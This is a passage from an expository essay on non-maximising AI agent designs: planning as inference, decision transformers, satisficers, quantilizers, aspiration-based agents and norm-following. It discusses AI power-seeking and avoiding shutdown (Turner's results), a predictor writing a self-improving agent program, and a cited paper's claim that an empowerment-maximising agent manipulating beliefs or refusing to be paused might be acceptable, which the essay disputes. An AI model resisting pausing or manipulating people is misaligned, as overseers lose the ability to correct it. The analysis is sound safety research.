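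In a made-up example, 1,000 laboratories have each tried once to grow a very pure crystal. Of these, 900 used a standard method that works 10 per cent of the time, 90 used a slow method that works half the time, and 10 used a new method that works 90 per cent of the time. The successes therefore number 90, 45 and 9, or 144 in all. If a laboratory succeeded, the chance that it used the standard method is

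0.9 × 0.1 / 0.144 = 0.625.

The table gives the probability of each method before and after conditioning on success. Conditioning again multiplies by the success rates again, as if the same method had succeeded twice in a row.

| Method | Success rate | Usual share | Conditioned once | Conditioned twice | Conditioned ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.227 | 0.000 |
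| Slow | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.3125 | 0.568 | 0.025 |
| New | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0625 | 0.205 | 0.975 |
| Chance that a method drawn this way works | | 14.4% | 27.5% | 49.1% | 89.0% |

A maximiser would always choose the new method and succeed 90 per cent of the time. Someone who conditions once and draws a method from the result succeeds only 27.5 per cent of the time. That is nearly twice the usual rate, but it is still low because most of the successful laboratories used the standard method and were lucky, so the draw usually picks that method. Always choosing the most probable method would be worse, because that is still the standard one, which works 10 per cent of the time.

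The calculation correctly identifies which method a successful laboratory probably used, but it is a mistake to treat the result as advice on which method to choose. In longer plans, the model can also assume lucky events along the way and predict that everything will go well, because it starts from the premise that the plan succeeded. Researchers call this *optimistic inference*.

The problem comes from chance. If each method either always worked or always failed, conditioning on success would rule out the ones that fail, and any remaining method would work. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) makes the more general point that several kinds of inference give equally good plans when the results of actions are certain, but plans of differing quality when results depend on chance.

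### Removing the luck

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, avoids the problem by inferring a policy instead of a successful course of events. He gives each policy a weight that depends on its average reward. In the crystal example, if success is worth k and failure nothing, a method with success rate s gets the weight

exp(k × s).

An older approach, which he criticises, takes the exponential of the reward in each possible outcome and then averages, which gives

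s × exp(k) + (1 − s).

When k is large, the second formula is close to s × exp(k). The factor exp(k) is the same for every method, so it cancels out and leaves the result of conditioning once. Suppose k is 10 and we multiply each weight by the method's usual share. (Tolpin starts with equal weights.) His formula then gives the new method a probability of 84 per cent, and the older formula gives it 6 per cent. As success becomes more valuable, his figure approaches 100 per cent, but the other stays at about 6 per cent.

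Tolpin interprets any remaining spread between policies as uncertainty about what the agent prefers, whereas a common method adds an extra reward for being unpredictable. In one of his examples, an agent can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or take an action that gives no reward and may return it to the same choice. Under his approach, the agent collects the reward of 1 with a probability of 73 per cent, however likely the other action is to lead back. If that likelihood is 90 per cent, his equation for the other method implies a probability of only about 22 per cent at each choice. The probability is lower because returning to the choice lets the agent earn the extra reward for unpredictability again.

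Correcting planning as inference so that it no longer gives plans credit for luck makes it much more like ordinary maximisation. Nuijten and colleagues say that another correction essentially turns the inference into maximising expected reward. In their task with the key and the door, the version with that correction succeeded in 89 of 100 runs, while a version without it succeeded in 4.

A planner also has to account for the agent's ability to react to what it sees along the way. Suppose every route to a goal begins with the same action, but chance then decides whether the agent should turn left or right. If each is equally likely, "act, then turn left" and "act, then turn right" both fail half the time. A planner that compares fixed sequences may reject both, although "act, look, then turn the correct way" always works. Nuijten and colleagues built a maze to test this. A method that evaluated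 fixed sequences succeeded in 61 per cent of 200 runs, while two methods that accounted for future reactions succeeded in 94 and 100 per cent.

### Decision transformers and diffusion planners

In 2021, Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, which applies conditioning to records of past behaviour. They trained a neural network, of the kind used for language, to predict each action from what had happened so far and the total reward still to come. A user who wants good performance specifies a high total, and the network predicts the actions that usually go with it. On Atari games and simulated robots, it matched or beat the leading methods of the time for learning from a fixed set of records.

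A diffusion planner generates a whole course of events at once. Diffuser, which Michael Janner, Yilun Du and colleagues published in 2022, starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a plausible sequence of states and actions, much as an image generator produces a picture. An estimate of the reward guides each step. A later system, Decision Diffuser, instead takes a high reward as an input and generates a sequence to match it.

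These systems can also recommend actions that succeeded through luck. A Decision Transformer trained on the 1,000 laboratories and asked for a success would mostly recommend the standard method. In *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba showed that this failure occurs when outcomes depend partly on chance. They address it by grouping similar behaviour and replacing each recorded result with the group's average. The recorded results for the three methods would then be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and someone who asked for 0.9 would get the new method.

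More recent work on diffusion planners has moved some of the optimisation outside the predictor. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025), Haofei Lu and colleagues trained more than 6,000 models and found that generating plans without steering and then selecting the best could work better than steering the generation. This applies best-of-n to plans instead of written responses. In the crystal example, 100 draws from what laboratories usually do would include the new method about 63 per cent of the time. A selector that knew the success rates would then choose it, without making the predictor any more goal-directed.

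### Are effective plans dangerous in themselves?

Keeping goals out of a predictor may not make its plans safe if selection can turn ordinary predictions into very effective plans. The writer Veedrac argues this in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story about a model that predicts text and has no wants or long-term plans. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

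The program is a simple agent. The model wrote it because it was trained to give good answers and this was one, not because it wanted to become an agent. Veedrac imagines that, if the user ran it, the program might grow into a swarm of programs that improve one another. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could suggest using a different model. On this view, the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, which makes dangerous things achievable, and agents are simply an effective tool.

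Yudkowsky and Soares have defended a similar view. Their colleague Rob Bensinger states it in a form close to planning as inference in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written down, knowing only that it would achieve some very ambitious technological goal. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

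The new method in the crystals example might also release a poisonous gas that nobody has noticed because so few laboratories have used it. Using the method would then be equally harmful whether a maximiser or a predictor recommended it, so the argument is right about the plan. But how a system chooses plans affects how often the harm occurs. Laboratories following their usual habits choose the new method 1 per cent of the time, someone who conditions once chooses it 6.25 per cent of the time, and a maximiser always chooses it. Quantilizers are meant to exploit this difference.

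That protection weakens as the goal becomes harder. Suppose the laboratories need a much purer crystal, which the standard method produces once in 100,000 attempts, the slow method once in 1,000, and the new method still nine times in ten. A single round of conditioning on success now gives the new method a probability of about 99 per cent. Conditioning a predictor on a result that familiar methods almost never achieve is therefore much like using a maximiser, even though nobody has searched for the highest-scoring option.

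The starting distribution also matters. Bensinger draws from all the plans that could be written down, but a model trained on human records starts from what people tend to do. If a familiar plan has a reasonable chance of success, the model will usually produce it.

The success rates don't make the new method poisonous, so the argument also needs a reason to expect effective plans to be dangerous. In the discussion beneath Veedrac's story, one commenter pointed out that an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is a harmless number. Veedrac agreed, but replied that such a task leaves little room for dangerous solutions. The commenter then suggested that broader tasks might be different because human life depends on many conditions, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, staying within narrow limits, and pushing hard on one thing tends to disturb others. This is plausible for open-ended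 goals pursued without limit, but the discussion supports it with thought experiments and gives no way to tell how ambitious a goal must be to be dangerous.

Another critic objected that agents have to think while they carry out a plan, so it is misleading to separate a clever plan from the agency needed to execute it. Veedrac replied that the programs in the story do choose their actions step by step. The maze results partly support the critic's point, since the methods that planned for their own reactions did better than the one that compared fixed sequences. In an unpredictable world, a very effective plan may have to include something that watches events and responds to them, which is much of what people mean by an agent.

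*Agents are dangerous*, a short wiki entry, accepts that optimisation is potentially dangerous but says that agents are even more likely to be dangerous. It argues that an agent with general-purpose search can optimise anything its model of the world covers, and can also give itself more power to optimise. Veedrac thinks that agency uses power but isn't the source of it, and notes that having goals doesn't make a dog dangerous.

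They differ mainly on how much safety comes from using a system only to make predictions. In the story, the user reads the program, sees what it might do and doesn't run it. That is real protection, but only if a person understands the plan and decides whether to carry it out. Coding agents now routinely run programs they have just written, often before anyone has read them.

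## Can an agent pursue a goal without maximising?

If very effective plans can be dangerous, one way to make an agent safer is to stop it from seeking the most effective plan. It could accept the first plan that is good enough, choose at random among the better familiar plans, or aim for a range instead of a maximum. Researchers have developed each idea in enough detail to show what it guarantees and where it fails.

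### Satisficing as a stopping rule

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon argued that economists' model of choice assumes more knowledge and ability to calculate than people have. In his simpler model, a person divides results into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first with a satisfactory result. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers it. Simon called the dividing line an aspiration level, and thought it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. He later named this behaviour *satisficing*.

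The model also covers choices with several standards. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can take the first one that is satisfactory in all three respects, without converting them to a common scale. However, if the school panel had used this method and required a score of at least 6 for both knowledge and support, it would have appointed the weaker all-rounder, even though that candidate had the lowest total at every weight the panel was willing to use.

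Satisficing can be the best way to maximise when searching is expensive. Suppose a house seller gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anything from $100,000 to $200,000, and each week of waiting costs her $2,000. The table shows the average results of three rules, in thousands of dollars.

| Lowest offer she accepts | Weeks on the market | Sale price | Cost of waiting | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
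| 150 | 2 | 175 | 4 | 171 |
| 180 | 5 | 190 | 10 | 180 |
| 190 | 10 | 195 | 20 | 175 |

No other threshold does better than 180. The seller satisfices as a procedure, but her standard is still maximisation. She wants as much money as possible, and would take the higher of two acceptable offers if they arrived together.

### When the threshold becomes the goal

An AI designer might instead make the threshold the whole goal, so that the agent aims only for its expected utility to reach a set level, and exceeding that level makes no difference. Stuart Armstrong argued that such an agent could easily succeed by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser achieves the highest expected utility available, so it will reach the threshold if that is possible. Building a separate maximiser would work just as well.

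This shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, but not that it will, because any other plan that reaches the threshold is equally acceptable. The danger is greatest for an agent that prefers plans that are easy to find, because "build something that maximises this" is a short plan that the agent can adopt without first working out how to reach the threshold.

Armstrong also described a *doubly bounded satisficer*, an agent that tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. It has no such reason to become a maximiser, because that would usually push its expected utility above the upper limit. Becoming a minimiser would push it below the lower one.

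An agent that tries to keep its expected reward between two limits behaves rather oddly. Suppose it will see two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and receives the one it picks. Picking the higher number gives two thirds on average, and picking at random gives one half. If its limits are 0.49 and 0.51, it can pick at random. If they are 0.57 and 0.59, it can toss a coin to decide whether to take the higher number or pick at random, which gives an average of 0.583. If they are 0.66 and 0.67, it has to take the higher number nearly every time, so it behaves much like a maximiser. The agent may also have reason to avoid information. If its limits are around one half and it always takes the higher number when it can see both, it would do better not to look, because looking raises its average to two thirds.

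The upper limit doesn't rule out every kind of maximising. When outcomes are certain, the agent could turn itself into a maximiser of a new function that is 1 when the original utility falls between the limits and 0 otherwise. When outcomes are uncertain, a maximiser of that function would try to make landing in the range as likely as possible, and might go to great lengths to remove a small risk of missing it.

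### Quantilizers

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which limits how far an agent's search can take it from familiar behaviour. A quantilizer needs a utility function, which may be flawed, and a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful person, would choose each option. It also needs a fraction, q. The agent then:

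1. ranks the options by utility;
2. keeps the best ones, going down the list until they make up a fraction q of the base distribution;
3. picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities in the base distribution.

We can apply this to the laboratories that grow crystals, where the standard method works 10 per cent of the time, the slow method 50 per cent and the new method 90 per cent.

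| Way of choosing | Standard | Slow | New | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual habits | 90% | 9% | 1% | 14.4% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 18.8% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 54% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

If the new method secretly releases a poisonous gas, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses the method ten times as often as the laboratories normally do. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer becomes a maximiser and uses the method every time.

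The proof of the general guarantee is short. Write γ(a) for the probability of option a in the base distribution. The quantilizer gives an option it keeps a probability of at most γ(a)/q, and gives every other option a probability of 0. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying each probability by the cost and adding up gives

expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

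If the trusted source causes a disaster once in 10,000 choices and q is 0.1, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000. The designer doesn't have to know what the disaster is or include it in the utility function, because the same inequality holds for every cost. The guarantee also doesn't depend on how hard the goal is. For the much purer crystal, conditioning on success almost always led to the new method, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 still uses it only 10 per cent of the time, so its chance of success is only about 9 per cent.

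Picking the best of n samples gives a similar guarantee. An option can be picked only if it is drawn, so its probability is at most n times its probability in the base distribution. With the 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues used in their largest test, this limit would allow a disaster with a base probability of one in 60,000 to happen every time.

### What repetition does to the guarantee

The guarantee covers a single choice. If a quantilizer makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. For the trusted source, the chance over 1,000 choices would be about 10 per cent.

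Harm that takes several steps is a bigger problem. Suppose a harmful scheme needs ten steps in a row, and the trusted source takes each one half the time for innocent reasons. The source then completes the scheme once in 1,024 attempts. If the utility function favours every step, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes each one with certainty and always completes the scheme. It only doubles the probability of each step, but over ten steps this multiplies the risk by 1,024.

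The agent could instead quantilize once, over complete ten-step plans. The chance that it chooses the scheme would then be at most 1 in 512. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so an agent can't list and rank them all. It could instead sample some complete plans from the trusted source and keep the best, if somebody can simulate the source over the whole task and judge the results.

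Safety also depends on the base distribution. Behaviour that is safe when people act slowly and watch one another may not be safe when a machine copies it thousands of times a day. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician who works on non-maximising agents, adds that dangerous ways of reaching a goal may not be rare enough for random choice to avoid them. He would use explicit safety criteria to choose among acceptable plans.

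### Goals as ranges

Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project based at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. He argues that a powerful agent could make life very bad if it optimised an objective even slightly different from human welfare. Welfare theorists still disagree after centuries of trying to define welfare, so he doubts that anyone can write the objective down correctly. He also thinks it unclear whether people can, or even want to, keep AI systems from becoming powerful. He concludes that no powerful AI agent should optimise any objective. He considers this necessary for safety but not sufficient.

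The first premise is the one to question, because the proxy model predicts severe harm only when optimisation goes far enough and the things the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. But the argument is about very capable agents, and it is reasonable to worry that they would meet both conditions.

SatisfIA instead specifies a goal as an *aspiration*, a level or range that some quantity should reach. For example, a climate-managing system would be asked to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, rather than to maximise a function of temperature and GDP. Unlike a satisficer, which still has an objective on which more is better and merely stops early, an aspiration-based agent does not prefer one end of the range to the other.

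Aspirations can cover several quantities at once. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) mentions making a cup of tea as a task that a designer might express this way. For illustration, the designer could ask for 200 to 250 millilitres of tea, at 60 to 70 degrees, within ten minutes, using one tea bag. The range can also include trade-offs. In another example from the paper, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each, and it never has to combine apples, oranges and money into a single score.

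These ranges apply to averages, which can be misleading. A machine that makes tea at 90 degrees half the time and 40 degrees the other half averages 65 and meets the request. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) discusses a much worse case, in which an agent that has to restore the climate, as measured by average temperature, could hit the target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

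A designer can limit the spread of outcomes. For a household's stock of apples, Heitzig, Dima and Fischer suggest an average of 26, a standard deviation of at most 3, and at least a 95 per cent chance of having ten or more. They also require at least a 95 per cent chance that 8 billion people survive. They mean this only as an illustration, but taken literally it would allow the shopping trip to carry up to a 5 per cent chance of mass death. A designer who uses ranges has to be as careful about what she permits as one who writes an objective.

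### How an aspiration passes from step to step

The basic algorithm makes the expected total of one quantity equal a chosen value. At each step, the agent:

1. works out, for each action, the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after taking it;
2. gives each action its own aspiration, which is the current aspiration if that lies within the action's range and otherwise the nearest end of the range;
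3. picks one action whose aspiration is no higher than the current one and another whose aspiration is no lower, and chooses between them at random so that the average is right;
4. takes the chosen action and observes the result;
5. sets its next aspiration at the same relative position in the new range as the action's aspiration had in the old one.

If the two actions have aspirations E₋ and E₊ and the current aspiration is E, the probability of the higher one is

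p = (E − E₋) / (E₊ − E₋).

For example, if the actions are worth 2 and 10 and the aspiration is 5, the agent chooses the second with probability 0.375, which gives an average of 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 2 = 5.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer give the example of a robot whose goal is to get 2.5 apples on average. It starts at home and can stay there, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a two-thirds chance of arriving before closing time. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

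| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Aspiration for this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot considers walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys one pack. If it considers public transport and staying at home, it takes public transport, because that action alone can meet the aspiration of 2.5 apples. Public transport yields between 2 and 4 apples on average, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market in time, it can get between 3 and 6 apples, so its new aspiration is a quarter of the way along that range, at 3.75. It meets this by buying two packs a quarter of the time and one pack otherwise. If it arrives too late, it gets nothing. It has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time, so the average is two thirds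 of 3.75, which is 2.5.

A simpler rule would reduce the agent's aspiration by the amount it has already received. This fails when an early gain exceeds the aspiration and can't be given back. Suppose the aspiration is 10, and the first step gives either 15 or 1 with equal probability. The agent keeps the 15 if it is lucky and collects another 9 if it receives 1, so its average total is 12.5. To average 10, it has to settle for a total of 5 when it is unlucky. Rescaling has this effect because it allows for good and bad luck in advance.

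Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that the algorithm always meets its target on average if the target is achievable, the agent's model of the world is correct, and the task is finite and never returns to an earlier state. Dima and colleagues extend the guarantee to several quantities. With two quantities, the agent starts from three reference policies, whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle. It can reach any point in the triangle by mixing these policies, and it shifts and shrinks the acceptable region to fit as it goes. The work of preparing for a task grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states.

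The basic algorithm still involves some maximising. To find the ranges, the agent calculates what it would get by maximising the quantity and by minimising it. If it then takes an action whose range doesn't include the current aspiration, it behaves like a maximiser or a minimiser from then on. The robot that walks to the market does this when it buys the smallest number of apples it can. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer suggest using two more moderate policies to define the ranges. This would make extreme behaviour less common but also exclude some totals the agent could otherwise reach.

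### Choosing among acceptable actions

An objective usually has one best policy or a few equivalent ones, but many policies can meet an aspiration. The project aims to use this freedom to choose safer policies. Heitzig discussed safety criteria in April 2024, using deliberately simple examples.

In one of them, an agent needs fourteen apples within seven days and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One criterion keeps the agent's aspiration near the middle of the range it can still reach. Another keeps each day's change in the stock of apples close to zero, the middle of what is possible in a day. Both were meant to discourage extreme actions.

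| Criterion the agent minimises | Apples harvested each day |
|---|---|
| Distance of the aspiration from the middle of its range | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Size of each day's change | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| The sum of the two | 6, 4, 2, 1, then 1 or 0 until it has fourteen |

The first agent rushes, the second procrastinates, and all three harvest the maximum on at least one day. Harvesting two apples a day would have met the goal with no extreme action, but both criteria depend only on the next step. Heitzig therefore proposes criteria that depend on later steps too, such as how much disorder the agent could cause if it tried, or how different the final state of the world will be from the initial one. The example is a warning about all such criteria, because both next-step criteria sounded sensible until somebody worked out the consequences.

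### The learning experiments

The planning algorithms assume that the agent already has a good model of the world. Heitzig and an intern had first tried to build agents that learn from experience. They modified Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action.

At every step, their simplest version aimed for a fixed fraction of the distance between the worst action and the best. In a task where the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, its total rose in proportion to the fraction. In most tasks, an action also affects which choices come next, and the total was no longer proportional to the fraction. In one small example, the total was 20 times the square of the fraction, so an agent told to aim halfway got 5 out of a possible 20. A designer therefore couldn't tell which fraction would produce the total she wanted.

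A second version had a target for the whole task and rescaled it at each step. It showed some promise with the slot machines but did poorly in more complex settings, where the cruder rule of subtracting the rewards received was more stable. A third version used two separately trained estimates as upper and lower bounds. After a million training steps, rescaling matched the cruder rule in two environments but still did poorly at crossing an empty grid.

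The intern thought the difficulty arose because aspirations require more accurate estimates than maximising does. Suppose two actions are worth 4 and 10, but a half-trained agent estimates them at 2 and 5. A maximiser still picks the better action, because the estimates are in the right order. An agent aiming for an average of 4 chooses the second action with probability (4 − 2)/(5 − 2), or two thirds, and actually averages 8. The agents did tend to overshoot in this way early in training. The experiments used small artificial environments over a two-month internship, so they don't show that the approach can't work with learning. Heitzig nevertheless switched to planning with a given model, so the proven guarantees apply to a setting that avoids this difficulty.

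### Can a good-enough plan still be extreme?

A reader of the project's work objected that the danger comes from a conflict between an agent's goals and ours, rather than from maximisation. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still expect people to shut it down, and might decide that the surest way to get its paperclips is to remove people's ability to interfere.

Heitzig accepts that conflicting goals are a severe problem, and says that aspirations may be one necessary ingredient of safety. He says a system should also refuse a task that interferes with other people's foreseeable goals, and that for the most powerful systems, some form of human jury might have to approve each plan. He expects such a jury to reject nearly all requests to maximise something. He also wants each aspiration to include a probability of success well below 100 per cent, because an agent that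 has to make success as likely as possible is optimising again.

The limit on success addresses the paperclip example, since the agent no longer gains anything by removing the last risk of failure. But it doesn't exclude the extreme plan. An agent asked to succeed 95 per cent of the time could carry out a ruthless, infallible plan on nineteen occasions out of twenty and do nothing on the other. Similarly, in Neth's example, an agent asked for happiness of 3.5 could leave beauty at 3, but could also let it fall to zero. A range removes the pressure to sacrifice whatever the designer left out, but gives the agent no reason to protect it.

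Quantilizers guard against extreme plans better than ordinary satisficers do, because an extreme plan that the trusted source would almost never choose stays unlikely. They work less well on unfamiliar tasks, because the source may have no good way of doing them.

### Do non-maximisers seek power?

The AI researcher Alex Turner and his colleagues formalised the worry about power in 2021. They proved that in certain environments, the best policies for most reward functions keep many options open, which often means avoiding being switched off. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to many decision rules that don't maximise, including some forms of satisficing and quantilizing.

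In a small example, an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. The four outcomes are assigned the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, with every order equally likely. A maximiser stays on unless being switched off is worth 4, so it stays on in three quarters of cases. A satisficer accepts either of the two best outcomes and picks between them at random. Both acceptable outcomes require staying on in half the orders, and only one does in the other half, so the satisficer also stays on three quarters of the time. On average, its lower standard makes no difference to how often it stays on.

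Heitzig replies that the argument seems to assume that an agent chooses uniformly at random among acceptable policies, which his agents don't do. He also says he found no formal proof of Turner's broader claim that every scheme based on expected utility has these incentives. The example supports him to some extent. If a quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a trusted source that chooses to be switched off 70 per cent of the time and each other outcome 10 per cent of the time, then, averaged over all the orders, the quantilizer lets itself be switched off 70 per cent of the time. This is the same rate as its source, so the larger number of outcomes in which it stays on no longer matters.

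A safety criterion can have the same effect, because it penalises power whatever the goal is. Heitzig's group has looked for measures of an agent's power that are computable in large environments, which he calls a key challenge. But a criterion can only be used to choose among plans that meet the aspiration. If the goal requires an agent to control a power grid for ten years, every acceptable plan gives the agent a lot of power and probably involves some resistance to being switched off.

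*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a system that follows learned rules of thumb, rather than reasoning like a classical maximiser, may still seek too much power. It relies partly on Turner's finding that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. This finding is weaker evidence about such a system than about a maximiser, because rules of thumb can be far from optimal. The paper is more convincing when it argues that a system trained without being given a model of the world can still learn to plan, so we can't conclude from the training method alone that a system is only following rules of thumb.

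### Does an objective come back?

Each of these designs involves some optimisation. Taylor proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any agent that meets its cost guarantee for every possible cost, so we can describe it as a maximiser with a limit on how much it may favour any option. An aspiration-based agent that always takes the safest acceptable action minimises a measure of danger subject to a constraint, which is a standard optimisation problem.

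Some critics object that any consistent agent must be maximising something. Like Shah, Heitzig accepts that any behaviour can be described as maximising some function, but he calls this a mathematical triviality. He objects to an agent, or the process that trains it, choosing behaviour by searching for the maximum of a given function.

He concedes more to critics who say that the safety criteria are themselves an objective. If designers told the agent to minimise the sum of their criteria, they might have left something out, and the sum would be another misspecified objective. He therefore wants the agent to use the criteria loosely. It might discard actions that do badly on one criterion, discard some of the rest using another, and then choose randomly among those left, favouring the safer ones. This limits the damage from a flawed criterion, but it also makes the agent take the more dangerous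 actions more often when the criterion is right.

The project's own hypotheses also allow some optimisation. They rule out an agent maximising a function of the state or history of the world, but might allow it to maximise the randomness of its own policy, for instance. They don't cover an agent that gets another system to do the maximising, which is the problem Armstrong raised about satisficers. The introduction to *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the series of posts collected by Heitzig (2024), leaves that problem outside the project's scope for now.

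Heitzig's more recent work has an explicit objective. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an agent that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of goals they might have. The agent doesn't try to learn what anyone's actual goals are. It estimates how likely a person would be to attain each possible goal, with later success counting for less, and measures her power as

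power = log₂(sum of the squares of these figures).

Someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain has a power of 3. Squaring the chance of reaching each goal rewards reliability, so four goals that each have a 50 per cent chance count as much as one certain goal. When the agent combines the power of different people, it gives most weight to those who have least. With one setting of the formula, two people with a power of 3 each give a combined figure of 2, while two people with powers of 1 and 5 give about 0.9.

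The agent *softly maximises* a long-term version of this figure, so it usually, but not always, takes the better action. The parameter β controls how soft the maximising is. Suppose two actions lead with certainty to states whose long-term figures differ by 1. When β is 1, the agent takes the better action twice as often as the other. When β is 10, it takes the better action 1,024 times as often, which makes it a maximiser for nearly all practical purposes.

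The new objective that Heitzig and Potham propose may be better than most, but proposing one at all is a large retreat from the view that no powerful agent should optimise any objective. They argue that this objective gives an agent reasons to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, without a separate rule for each. They base this argument on simplified situations and leave larger tests to a companion paper.

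*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the approach, also warns that the agent might manipulate people's beliefs, shift power from some people to others, or refuse to be paused. The paper argues that it isn't clear these effects are undesirable, because the agent would do these things only when they increased people's combined power. This defence assumes that the formula measures human power correctly, but people would have most reason to pause the agent when the formula is wrong.

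## Can norms, practices or virtues take the place of an objective?

Satisficers, quantilizers and aspiration-based agents all decide by measuring outcomes. They differ from maximisers in how much of the measured quantity they seek, or in how far they search for it. An agent could also decide without measuring outcomes, by doing what people in its position normally do, keeping to the standards of its job, or acting as an honest and considerate person would. People make many decisions this way, and some researchers think AI systems should too.

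### Acting by completing a pattern

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, proposes an explanation of how people manage to behave as others expect. The theory assumes that every person has something like a large language model in the brain, which has absorbed a culture's common sense and can plausibly continue a description of a situation. On this theory, people predict what someone like them would do next and then do it, rather than acting to maximise a reward.

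Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She recalls that she is hungry and that she likes apples. Her network completes this description with "Alice eats the apple", so she eats it. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory of a rule against eating apples would deter her more strongly, and in many more situations. She needs no memory to stop her from eating a plate, because the network learned long ago that people don't eat plates. Afterwards she stores the episode, which can influence what she does next time. Memories that she recalls often enough gradually alter the network, and the behaviour becomes automatic.

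Alice can also ask herself questions before she acts and add the answers to the description. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, contrast two series of questions:

| Rationality | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| What are my options? | What kind of situation is this? |
| What would follow from each? | What kind of person am I? |
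| Which has the highest expected value? | What does a person like me do in a situation like this? |

They don't claim that people literally talk to themselves this way. They regard both series as learned habits, and think something like the second guides most social behaviour. The first is the norm in some communities. For example, reviewers may reject an economist's paper if it violates the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who decides without a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble.

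The group defines a norm as behaviour that a widely shared pattern of approval and disapproval encourages. Disapproval works mainly as information rather than as a negative reward. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister never hears of it and so isn't punished, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave.

### Two theories that fit the same facts

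Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour and think reward-based theories are general enough to account for all the facts. In their 2024 paper, they argue that pattern completion can account for those facts too. If a description contains the words "the goal of game G is to maximize r", followed by the current state of the game and the question of what the player does next, a sufficiently powerful network will complete it with the move most likely to maximise r, perhaps after some reasoning. Their theory can therefore predict whatever a reward-based theory predicts.

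In the umbrella example, the description would contain the chance of rain and the walker's scores for the three outcomes. To complete it correctly, the network has to work out that taking the umbrella comes to 5 and leaving it comes to 4, or do something equivalent. This is optimisation as procedure, even if the walker has no general drive to maximise. Under this construction, maximising is one of the things people can learn to do, whereas reward-based theories treat it as the basis of everything they do. The construction's generality is also a weakness, because we can probably describe any behaviour as completing some pattern, just as we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function, so neither description rules out much by itself.

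Both theories fit the data, so the group prefers its own because it is simpler. One reason the 2024 paper gives is that both theories need a network that supplies common sense, but only a reward-based theory also needs someone to specify a reward function. Modellers find this hard, and a function that works in one study often fails in the next. The paper compares reward functions to the epicycles that Ptolemy added to make his astronomy fit the observations.

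Pattern completion has fewer basic mechanisms, but it may not have fewer things that a modeller can adjust. A researcher who uses the theory has to choose which memories to supply, which questions the person asks and how to word them, and the network itself may contain billions of learned numbers. The researcher can change the wording after seeing the results as easily as they could change a reward function.

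The second reason is better. Reward-based theories usually start from people's tastes, while pattern completion is also meant to explain where tastes come from. Someone who has often listened happily to sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music may conclude that she is the kind of person who likes it, and choose it again. Here the behaviour causes the preference. Reward-based theories can be extended with a slower process that shapes tastes over time, and the paper concedes that such additions work, but they make the theory more complicated.

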